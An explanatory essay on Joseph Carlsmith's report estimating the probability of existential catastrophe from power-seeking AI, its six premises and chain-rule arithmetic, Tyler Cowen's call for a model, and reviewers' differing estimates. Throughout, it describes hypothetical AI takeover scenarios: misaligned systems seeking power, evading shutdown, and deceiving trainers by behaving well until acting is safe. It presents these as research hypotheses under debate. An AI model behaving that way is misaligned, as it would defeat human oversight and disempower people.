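# Breaking AI takeover into premises with probabilities: did it supply the missing model of AI doom?

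## The 2023 demand for a model and the report offered in reply

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain and permanently keep power over humanity against people's wishes. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree widely about how likely it is. To make the disagreement easier to handle, some of them have used a breakdown, an argument that splits the event into premises, puts a probability on each, and combines those into an overall probability. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a much-reviewed example in 2021, the power-seeking report, named for the idea that AI systems might seek power over people to reach their own goals. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who fear AI catastrophe had never produced a model of it, and some of his listeners pointed to Carlsmith's report.

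### What Cowen asked for

Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, made the complaint on the podcast EconTalk, in the episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (15 May 2023). He was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, whom the host, Russ Roberts, had interviewed a week earlier in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023). People who share Yudkowsky's view feel that they have been writing for twenty years and nobody listens, but Cowen said he had been inviting them to join the conversation all along. He had asked well-informed acquaintances whether there was "any actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end, and as far as he could find out, "there isn't a single model done."

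Cowen compared AI risk with COVID and climate change. He said that anyone worried about those can look up a model, decide whether they like it, and see it "tested against data". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI catastrophe write, transcribes the key passages. In them, Cowen said, "Show us your models," and "Let us see their assumptions."

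Cowen had already made a more detailed version of the demand in April, on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he described asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for the leading refereed paper on the risk, in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that worked toward showing the risk to be fairly high. (In economics, calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that its output matches known figures.) He took GPT-4's answer to mean "nothing, there is no such paper". He suggested *Nature* or *Science*, granted that top journals can be closed or unfair, and proposed that authors could at least put a paper online with its referee reports and then try a lesser journal.

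He reasoned that a large risk should be easy to model. If the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, someone should be able to show "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". He asked young readers what they would infer from such a shortage of refereed, model-based papers in any other field. He also said that none of this made the claims about extreme risk wrong.

Taken together, the podcast and the post contain four requests:

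- assumptions stated openly enough for others to dispute them
- a mathematical model of the process
- a test of the model against data
- publication in the form that scientists recognise

A second April post shows more clearly what kind of mathematics Cowen wanted. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans, and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen replied, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one. He said a model should include two things. First, people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so early selection will favour systems that please people. Second, people can offer AIs what economists call principal-agent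 contracts, in which one party sets another's rewards so that the other benefits from serving the first party's interests. A model of this sort derives the outcome from how actors with incentives respond to one another, which a list of probabilities does not do, even if it also has numbers and a formula.

Richard Ngo, who was on the worried side and then worked on OpenAI's governance team, agreed that his field had been remiss in not writing more formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. In his comment, which Marginal Revolution (2023) republished, he said he wanted to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would want it investigated whether they put the probability nearer 10% or 90%.

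### A report two years older than the demand

Under the forum post, one commenter answered Cowen's challenge with a link to "the Carlsmith model" but doubted that Cowen would like it. Cowen had already rejected it in an addendum to his April post on Marginal Revolution. There he linked to the power-seeking report and two other papers as examples of what he had looked at, and wrote that they were "not close to counting for my search".

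Carlsmith had released the report as a public draft in April 2021. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He wrote the report for its project investigating the big assumptions behind its grants, but the views were his own. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises in its abstract, running from the feasibility of building powerful AI agents to the permanent loss of human control, all by 2070, and arrives at a probability of about 5%.

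Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the draft. On 16 December 2021 Carlsmith posted links to the reviews by reviewers who had agreed to publication, with some of his responses, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). The reviewers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, and academic philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace. In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen above 10%. A version went up on the preprint server arXiv that June, and Cowen linked to that version in April 2023, a month before the podcast.

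More reviews followed the podcast. Carlsmith added one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and on 18 October 2023 he added the verdicts of 21 superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The company Good Judgment had recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy.

So the report was not written in answer to Cowen, and its stated purpose was more modest than the one he had in mind. Carlsmith mainly hoped "not to push for a specific number" but to lay out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them. He warned that his premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. Still, the report already had some of what Cowen wanted. Its assumptions were numbered, and it had been online alongside its reviews for sixteen months when he proposed that arrangement. The reviews were a looser check than a journal's, since the funder chose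 the reviewers and no editor could reject the report.

Cowen and Carlsmith were also discussing risks of different sizes. Cowen argued that a risk of 30% or more should be possible to model clearly. Carlsmith first estimated the risk at 5%, and later said only that it was above 10%. Someone could accept Cowen's argument about the extreme views and still wonder how clear a model to expect at these lower numbers.

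### Credences and catastrophes

In March 2023 Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other imaginable future. Scott Alexander objected in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the phrase could mean 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%, and that Cowen had not said which. Alexander's own estimate was 33%.

That number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. One way to interpret a credence is through bets. If your credence in a takeover by 2070 is 5%, you should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one black ball from an urn of twenty. Nobody can get this credence by counting cases, because there is no set of past civilisations that built advanced AI and either survived or did not. Carlsmith described his own figure as subjective and "highly-unstable". He gave it anyway because he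 thought a phrase like "significant risk" would convey less about what he believed and be harder to disagree with.

Carlsmith takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and on most views so would a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems whose goals are bad for them. Writers often treat existential catastrophe and extinction as the same thing, and Alexander's essay gives the same 33% for "existential risk from AI" in one place and for human extinction in another. Carlsmith's 5% is also narrower, because it covers only catastrophes that happen before 2070 and come about through AI systems seeking power. The two numbers are therefore estimates of different things, and comparing them directly overstates how precisely we know what the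 two men disagree about.

### Multiplying through a chain

A small example covers most of the probability theory that a breakdown needs. Suppose you have to change trains. There is a 30% chance that your first train runs late, and if it does, a 50% chance that you miss your connection.

The 50% is a conditional probability: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation is P(missed | late), where the vertical bar means "given". To get the probability that both things happen, you multiply:

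P(late and missed) = P(late) × P(missed | late) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of claims. For three claims A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Carlsmith gives each new premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have come true, and he marks this in his list of premises. The fourth, for instance, carries the tag "| (1)–(3)".

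The chain rule is a theorem, so if every conditional probability is right, the product is right. This holds however long the chain is, and even if the claims depend on one another. Errors in the product come from wrong conditional probabilities, and it is easier to get those wrong than it sounds.

Suppose you also have a 3% chance of missing the connection when your first train is on time, perhaps because you go to the wrong platform. Your total chance of missing it is then 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 17%. If someone asks you for the second number in the chain and you forget to assume that the first train is late, you might give this total of 17% instead of the correct 50%. The product is then 0.30 × 0.17, or about 5%, which is a third of the correct 15%.

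The 15% in the example is also easy to misread. It is the chance of missing the connection *after a late train*. The overall chance of missing the connection is slightly higher, because a passenger could also miss it by going to the wrong platform.

"The train is late and you miss the connection" is a conjunctive claim, because both things have to happen. "You miss the connection, one way or another" is disjunctive, because any one of several routes is enough. This difference in structure has a large effect on the overall probability. If an outcome has six requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, its probability is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If there are instead six independent routes to it, each with only a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, which is nearly as high. An outcome with six requirements fails if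 any one of them fails, so you can describe the same future as a chain of things that must go wrong for disaster or as a set of things that must go right for safety. People may well give different probabilities depending on which description they see.

Carlsmith's argument depends on six premises all being true. The commenter who offered it to Cowen also complained that this conjunctive structure did not feel like a good fit for AI risk. The structure may bias the answer, if the same people would give a higher or lower probability when estimating the final outcome directly. It is also unclear whether the numbers mean anything, since there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Even if the method is sound and the numbers are meaningful, is a product of one person's credences the kind of model Cowen requested, one whose workings other people could test against data?

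## How the power-seeking report gets from six premises to one number

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six conditional probabilities. To understand what each one measures, you need to know which AI systems worried him and what he thought they might do.

### The systems and the failure

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion.
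- Agentic planning: they make plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carry them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

He calls a system with all three an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

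An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent, or even match humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low and warned that some systems above it might be too weak to threaten anyone. A low bar makes it more likely that such systems will exist by a given date, but it should also make people less confident that these systems could take over.

Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking. In his March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he explained misalignment by comparing two employees. One gives a bad presentation because they lack competence. The other steals your money in some clever way, which takes competence but serves the wrong aim. Misaligned behaviour is like the theft in that it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. It becomes misaligned power-seeking when it involves gaining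 or keeping power.

Carlsmith expects the two to go together because power is useful for almost any objective. A strategically aware planner with a bad objective would usually do better with more money and computing power, and with nobody able to switch it off. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, is why he thinks such a failure would be worse than a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, since the AI would try to stop people from containing the damage. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems meant to prove instrumental convergence mathematically do not establish the version that the argument depends on.

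A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS means power-seeking) if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. This is a fairly weak standard, because a system with dangerous objectives could meet it if its operators limited its abilities and kept it out of situations where it would misbehave. Carlsmith said in the comments under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) that he had previously thought of alignment as giving AI systems objectives that would be safe to pursue at any level of capability. The weaker standard left room for other solutions, which affects one of his lowest probability estimates.

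### The premises and Carlsmith's reasons

All six premises are about what will happen by 2070, a year Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Carlsmith starts with timelines, giving 65% to the premise that it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build APS systems. He relies mainly on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy and says little in the report to defend the number. He cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by 2070. He also cites a 2017 survey of experts, which shows how much such forecasts can depend on how the question is framed. Depending on the wording, the median expert gave more than 30% or more than 50% to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by the same year.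 Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a number under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

The next premise, at 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The premise therefore doesn't require anyone to want strategically aware planners for their own sake. His main reason for the 80% is that planning and a broad understanding of the world seem necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of what people want AI to do. Developers might also get these properties without aiming for them, for example by training a system on huge amounts of text. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems, which together don't amount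 to an APS system, will be good enough. He said on the forum that working on the report had made him take this possibility more seriously.

The alignment premise is that developers will find it much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are not, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gives this 40%. One reason to expect difficulty is that developers have to train on proxies for what they want. If people reward a system for behaviour they rate highly, a capable enough system might get high ratings by deceiving or manipulating them. Another reason is that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a system that cares about that result. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people use condoms to avoid having children.

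Carlsmith's number is below one half, partly because of the weak standard. He thought it plausible that training hard against any visible power-seeking would help a lot, especially if developers also controlled what their systems could do. The comparison also lowers the number, because a dangerous system has to look worth deploying. It might look that way by pretending to be aligned, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for. But he also noted that companies might deploy a system they had doubts about because it was very profitable or because a competitor was about to deploy one.

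Premise four is that some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests a rough threshold for "high-impact" of more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, and compares this with about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He gives this premise 65%, and says it would be much lower if he weren't assuming the earlier premises, that APS systems are feasible, that people have strong reasons to build them, and that dangerous ones are much easier to make than safe ones. He expects the least responsible developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow. But he also expects smaller accidents first, which might prompt an adequate response, and thinks companies and governments will have strong reasons to avoid mistakes costing trillions.

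The fifth premise is that this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives it 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of ending human control. He also notes that people sometimes rein in a technology, as when they cut back nuclear power after high-profile accidents and avoided human cloning. But he thinks such corrections could fail in several ways. AI capabilities might improve too quickly for people to learn from accidents. Safe systems might cost more or do less than unsafe ones, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might also behave well for a long time after deployment, until seeking power became worth the risk of detection.

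This premise probably has the thinnest argument relative to its importance. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader called it key and said that Carlsmith had not done enough to show how the problem would scale, disempower everyone and be permanent. Carlsmith broadly agreed that it needed more. The commenter also counted eleven ways he thought an AI system might gain power, and said that ten of them would work equally well for a small group of people controlling advanced AI.

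Carlsmith gives 95% to the final premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but admits that he hadn't thought about it much. The premise could be false if very intelligent systems tended to converge on good values, because a future under their control might then go well. He doubts that they would converge on those values just because the values are right. He points out that if you build a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. He also thinks that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but only if people choose it knowingly.

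### The multiplication

The chain rule now gives the probability that all six premises are true. The right-hand column shows the product after each step.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
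| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the result, to about 2.6%. This applies to both the probability for alignment, which Carlsmith discusses at length, and the one for catastrophe, which he barely considered.

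The two 40% figures, for the alignment and disempowerment premises, lower Carlsmith's total the most. Certainty about the alignment premise would raise the total from 5.1% to 12.8%, and certainty about both would raise it to 32%. Certainty about the catastrophe premise would raise it only to 5.4%.

People who disagree with him are unlikely to change just one number. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder than he does will probably also expect failures to be worse and harder to correct. If that person raises all three probabilities, the overall probability can rise quickly.

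The conditions are also easy to lose. Thorstad restates the argument with unconditional premises, and points out that Carlsmith's are conditional. Anyone who assigned probabilities to the unconditional versions and multiplied them could make the same mistake as the passenger who forgets to assume that the first train is late.

### What the 5% includes

The 5% covers only power-seeking by AI systems, so it excludes people using AI to seize power and AI systems that destroy humanity's potential without seeking power. Carlsmith says the number would be higher with a later deadline or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will exist.

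Even for misaligned power-seeking before 2070, Carlsmith considers the product a lower bound, because a takeover could still happen if a premise were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Systems that fall short of his APS definition might also seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, and calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

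On the forum he gave a looser limit, saying he didn't see the main scenarios outside his premises as making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%. If they added one or two points instead, their share would be between a sixth and a little over a quarter.

### The same argument with fewer premises, and in reverse

Carlsmith knew that how he divided the argument might affect the answer. People may find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final number. But he pointed out that using very few premises has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things need to happen. He tried other versions in an appendix.

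The shortest version has three premises. APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 gives 4.55%, which again rounds to 5%. The alignment figure drops from 40% to 35% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying without those incentives.

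The shorter version should give a probability at least as high as the six-premise version, because its three premises are true in any future where all six are. Instead it gives 4.55%, while the six-premise version gives 5.14%. By Carlsmith's own account, a difference that small is noise. Still, it suggests that he had some trouble keeping his estimates consistent across two versions of his own argument, though he says he tried to.

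He also restated the argument so that each premise describes a way for things to go well. In the six-premise version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, there is a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build them, and if there are, a 60% chance that aligned systems won't be much harder to build. The remaining probabilities are 35%, 60% and 5%. Each number is the original subtracted from 100%, so the chance of avoiding this catastrophe is about 95%.

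The reversed version makes it easier to see where Carlsmith's optimism came from. Each way of escaping contributes to the 95% its probability multiplied by the chance of getting that far down the chain. Infeasibility contributes 35 percentage points. Alignment not being much harder contributes 31 (60% of the 52% of futures that get that far), and weak incentives contribute 13. Only about 8 points come from humanity containing a disaster that has already passed the trillion-dollar mark. So in most of the futures Carlsmith considered safe, either the dangerous systems don't arrive by 2070 or safe ones turn out not to be much harder to build.

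The reversed numbers are the same estimates, so they aren't independent evidence for the 5%. They can only help readers notice whether a "60% chance that this goes well" strikes them differently from a "40% chance that this goes badly". Carlsmith doubted that the appendix removed much bias, because he was so used to thinking in terms of his six premises. Soares objected to the positive wording itself.

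### How firmly he held the number

When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The bottom of the range was 0.1% in the original draft. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

Some of his doubts didn't belong to any one premise. The whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The people he talked to most about AI risk, including his friends and colleagues, were also mostly worried about it. He said he had tried to account for both points in his numbers, but only hazily.

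In the comments under the forum post, a critic who found 5% far too low asked what evidence would raise it. Carlsmith answered that, among other things, it would help if a body of experts as large and established as the one studying climate change agreed on a much higher estimate. Those experts would need quantitative models as good as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and would need to understand the cause of the danger as clearly as the link between carbon emissions and warming. Carlsmith wrote this in 2021, two years before Cowen made his own comparison with climate models. Carlsmith clearly didn't think he had produced a model of that sort.

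### How his estimate changed

In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the premises. In an essay the following year, he said he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low.

He reached this by dividing out the timelines premise. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the chance that APS systems become feasible is 65%, then the chance of catastrophe once they are feasible is 5/65, or about 8%. That meant he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine even when looking at machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

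Carlsmith considered whether to trust this imagined fear. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. For AI, though, he decided that his future self would have more evidence and deserved more trust. This is reasonable, but it depends on how well he can predict his own reactions.

He changed his mind because of an overall judgement about the last five premises. He had estimated them one at a time, with reasons for each, but he didn't believe their combined probability of 8%. The breakdown did help him find the problem, because he couldn't have calculated the 8% without a separate number for timelines. If he kept timelines at 65%, a total above 10% would mean that the other five premises had a combined probability of at least 15%, about twice his original figure.

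On 22 March 2023, a few weeks before Cowen's complaint on EconTalk, Carlsmith released *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which is less than half the length of the original. He had prepared it for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. (Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) The book gave the argument an academic publisher, though not a science journal like the ones Cowen had suggested. In the paper's conclusion, Carlsmith compares developing AI to building "a second advanced species" that nobody yet understands and that may be much more powerful than humans and beyond their control.

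Carlsmith gave another estimate in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He had spent much of the past year working out the most promising plan he could for aligning superintelligent AI, and he wrote that this had made him more pessimistic. The new estimate has no deadline, and he didn't divide it into premises. It is consistent with his 2022 figure but could also be several times higher, and it doesn't show which of the six original numbers he would now change.

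## What happened when other people filled in the numbers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. Twelve allowed it to publish their answers, and Good Judgment later collected more from superforecasters. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from one in five million to more than three in four.

### The questionnaire and the reviewers

Leopold Aschenbrenner answered the standard reviewer form in August 2021 (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). He had to comment on each step of the argument and give a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. He also gave a probability for a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises hold. Open Philanthropy warned reviewers that the claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and said it wanted only a loose sense of what they believed.

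The reviewers had read Carlsmith's probabilities before they gave their own, and some kept his. Aschenbrenner adopted three of the six. He and three others gave Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, and two reviewers gave Carlsmith's 65% for timelines. Some of this agreement may be genuine, but people who hadn't seen Carlsmith's figures might well have disagreed with one another more.

Four of the twelve were academic philosophers: Thorstad, Wallace, Levinstein and Christian Tarsney. Soares, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety, AI governance or forecasting. Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, said he was less familiar with the debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

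Carlsmith also mentions a review by an academic economist who works on AI, but the economist declined to make it public in that format. Cowen's complaint about what counts as a model was an economist's complaint, so this review would have been the most useful one to read alongside it.

The table gives the reviewers' probabilities in per cent, from the lowest overall figure to the highest, with Carlsmith's own for comparison.

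| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage over $1 trillion | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
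| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | over 77 |

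In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares merged premises and so gave only three numbers. His 95% for alignment difficulty assumes only that APS systems are feasible, and his other 95% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The three numbers multiply to about 77%, but his own overall estimate was higher. He praised Carlsmith's report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low".

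The second anonymous reviewer's row is much harder to use. The reviewer may have meant the "over 99%" for timelines as over 0.99%. They also gave far less than 0.1% to the premise that permanently disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe, and Carlsmith suspected they had misread it. The reviewer may have been estimating the chance of the whole sequence, which would count the earlier premises twice.

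### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1% lowers the total from 5.1% to about 0.013%. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment with Thorstad's 0.5% lowers it to about 0.06%. Using Carlsmith's 40% for both premises raises Thorstad's total from one in five million to about 0.7%, which is higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

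Kokotajlo reached 65% by assigning a higher probability than Carlsmith to each of the six premises. Raising only one of Carlsmith's probabilities would not have been enough, since even certainty about alignment difficulty or disempowerment would only bring Carlsmith's total to about 13%.

Smaller differences also multiply into a large one. Lifland's estimate is higher than Garfinkel's on all six premises, never by more than a factor of five, but his total is about 74 times Garfinkel's (30% versus 0.4%). The totals alone don't show that the disagreement is spread across the premises, though alignment difficulty contributes the most.

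Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at an overall probability of 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to be feasible by 2070 (10%) but that misaligned ones would almost certainly do over a trillion dollars of damage (95%). He suspected that nobody would know how to build such systems without understanding their goals much better. The anonymous reviewer expected APS systems to be feasible (90%) and hard to align (80%), but gave only a 10% chance of damage on that scale, because people would learn from early failures.

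This affects how each of them should react to progress in AI. Carlsmith's 5% became 8% when he assumed that APS systems were feasible. The same calculation gives about 17% for Wallace, if disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, and about 2.5% for the anonymous reviewer. So if APS systems arrived tomorrow, by his own numbers Wallace should be about twice as worried as Carlsmith, even though his overall estimate was less than half of Carlsmith's.

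### Could people stop a system that had gone wrong?

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for damage above a trillion dollars but halved the probability of disempowerment, to 20%. He thought people would get a misaligned APS system under control. He argued that competitors and institutions already restrain powerful agents whose aims conflict with other people's, such as China and Amazon. A misaligned system would also face opponents with their own AI tools, such as specialised programs for defending computer networks. Governments could cut off its computing power by stopping chip shipments or, if necessary, bombing data centres.

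He also thought societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology, citing the suspension of the Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccine over very rare side effects while a more dangerous variant was spreading. He could imagine two exceptions. One was "foom", a sudden leap in which one system becomes far more capable than everything around it. The other was many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years, which he found implausible.

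Carlsmith replied that AI systems could disempower people without either of these. No single human has taken over the world, and groups of humans compete, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Misaligned AI systems might likewise hold one another in check while people lost power to all of them. The systems also wouldn't need to coordinate to fail together. If nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

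This is a good answer to the comparison with China, because China's rivals are also people, with roughly the same abilities. But it doesn't show that people with good tools would fall as far behind as chimpanzees have. Carlsmith thought this was their main disagreement. He saw such defences as a temporary fix at best, since the systems people were defending against would keep improving.

Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe followed from his optimism about control. He expected people to stop obviously dangerous systems, so the ones they failed to stop would mostly be only "subtly misaligned". He imagined an AI that maximised GDP, properly understood, but neglected opera, and compared its victory to the wrong party winning an election. He also thought an AI might simply end up with better values than people have. Carlsmith expected that in most of these futures people would have wanted to stop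 the AI but been unable to. He also doubted that GDP would still track human welfare once something very powerful was maximising it.

Aschenbrenner's 20% and Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment are not quite estimates of the same event. Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment, while Carlsmith left the question of whether it would be catastrophic to the next premise. Aschenbrenner said the later premises didn't fit the way he saw the problem.

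Kokotajlo put the probability of disempowerment at 95%. He thought much of the case for optimism depended on warning shots, meaning early accidents serious enough to alert people but small enough to survive. He saw many ways that suitable warnings might not happen, and he had little faith in how governments and companies would respond if they did. Soares added that only a system within a narrow range of capability could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be stoppable.

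In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith had raised the same possibility of a narrow band that Soares did, but he still gave people better than even odds of recovering from a trillion-dollar disaster. Splitting the argument into premises showed which step they disagreed about, but not how much weight that possibility deserved.

### Would a flawed system seek power at all?

In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel gave 15% for alignment difficulty, against Carlsmith's 40%, and called this their most important disagreement. He accepted one version of instrumental convergence: for most of the goals an AI could conceivably have, the best plan would involve harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubted that much could be inferred from this about the systems developers would actually train.

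He illustrated this with a self-driving toy car. The car has to turn its engine on to achieve almost any goal about where it should go, but you can easily train it to leave the engine off by giving it negative feedback whenever the engine starts. Giving the car many more possible speeds greatly increases the number of routes and goals that need the engine, but the training is just as easy as before. So you can't tell how hard it is to train a system not to seek power by counting the goals for which power would be useful.

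An AI could also have the wrong objectives without seeking power. Garfinkel imagined a system whose trainers penalised it for violence and for using a particular fire exit. Moved to another building, it still avoids violence but uses the fire exits there, because it has learned to avoid one door rather than fire exits in general. It is misaligned, but not in a way that would worry anyone.

Garfinkel wasn't persuaded by the comparison with evolution either. Violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors to reproduce, so it would be surprising if humans had no appetite for power, but developers would almost never reward an AI for murder. He left open whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash, which takes great care to prevent, or exploding trousers, which no sensible manufacturer would make by accident.

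Carlsmith liked the trousers example, and agreed that "things are really looking up" if power-seeking isn't a natural failure for systems that plan. But he worried more about developers rewarding good behaviour that had a bad motive than about them rewarding bad behaviour. A system that wanted power and understood its situation might behave perfectly during training so that it could act later. Its trainers would then reward the deception along with the behaviour. The toy car can't do this because it doesn't plan.

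Garfinkel could believe that planning made AI substantially more dangerous, but he wasn't sure how much. Carlsmith said he would feel much better if he knew that this sort of deception would never happen. Researchers can study in existing systems whether an AI that plans is likely to acquire this kind of hidden motive, which is a much narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity.

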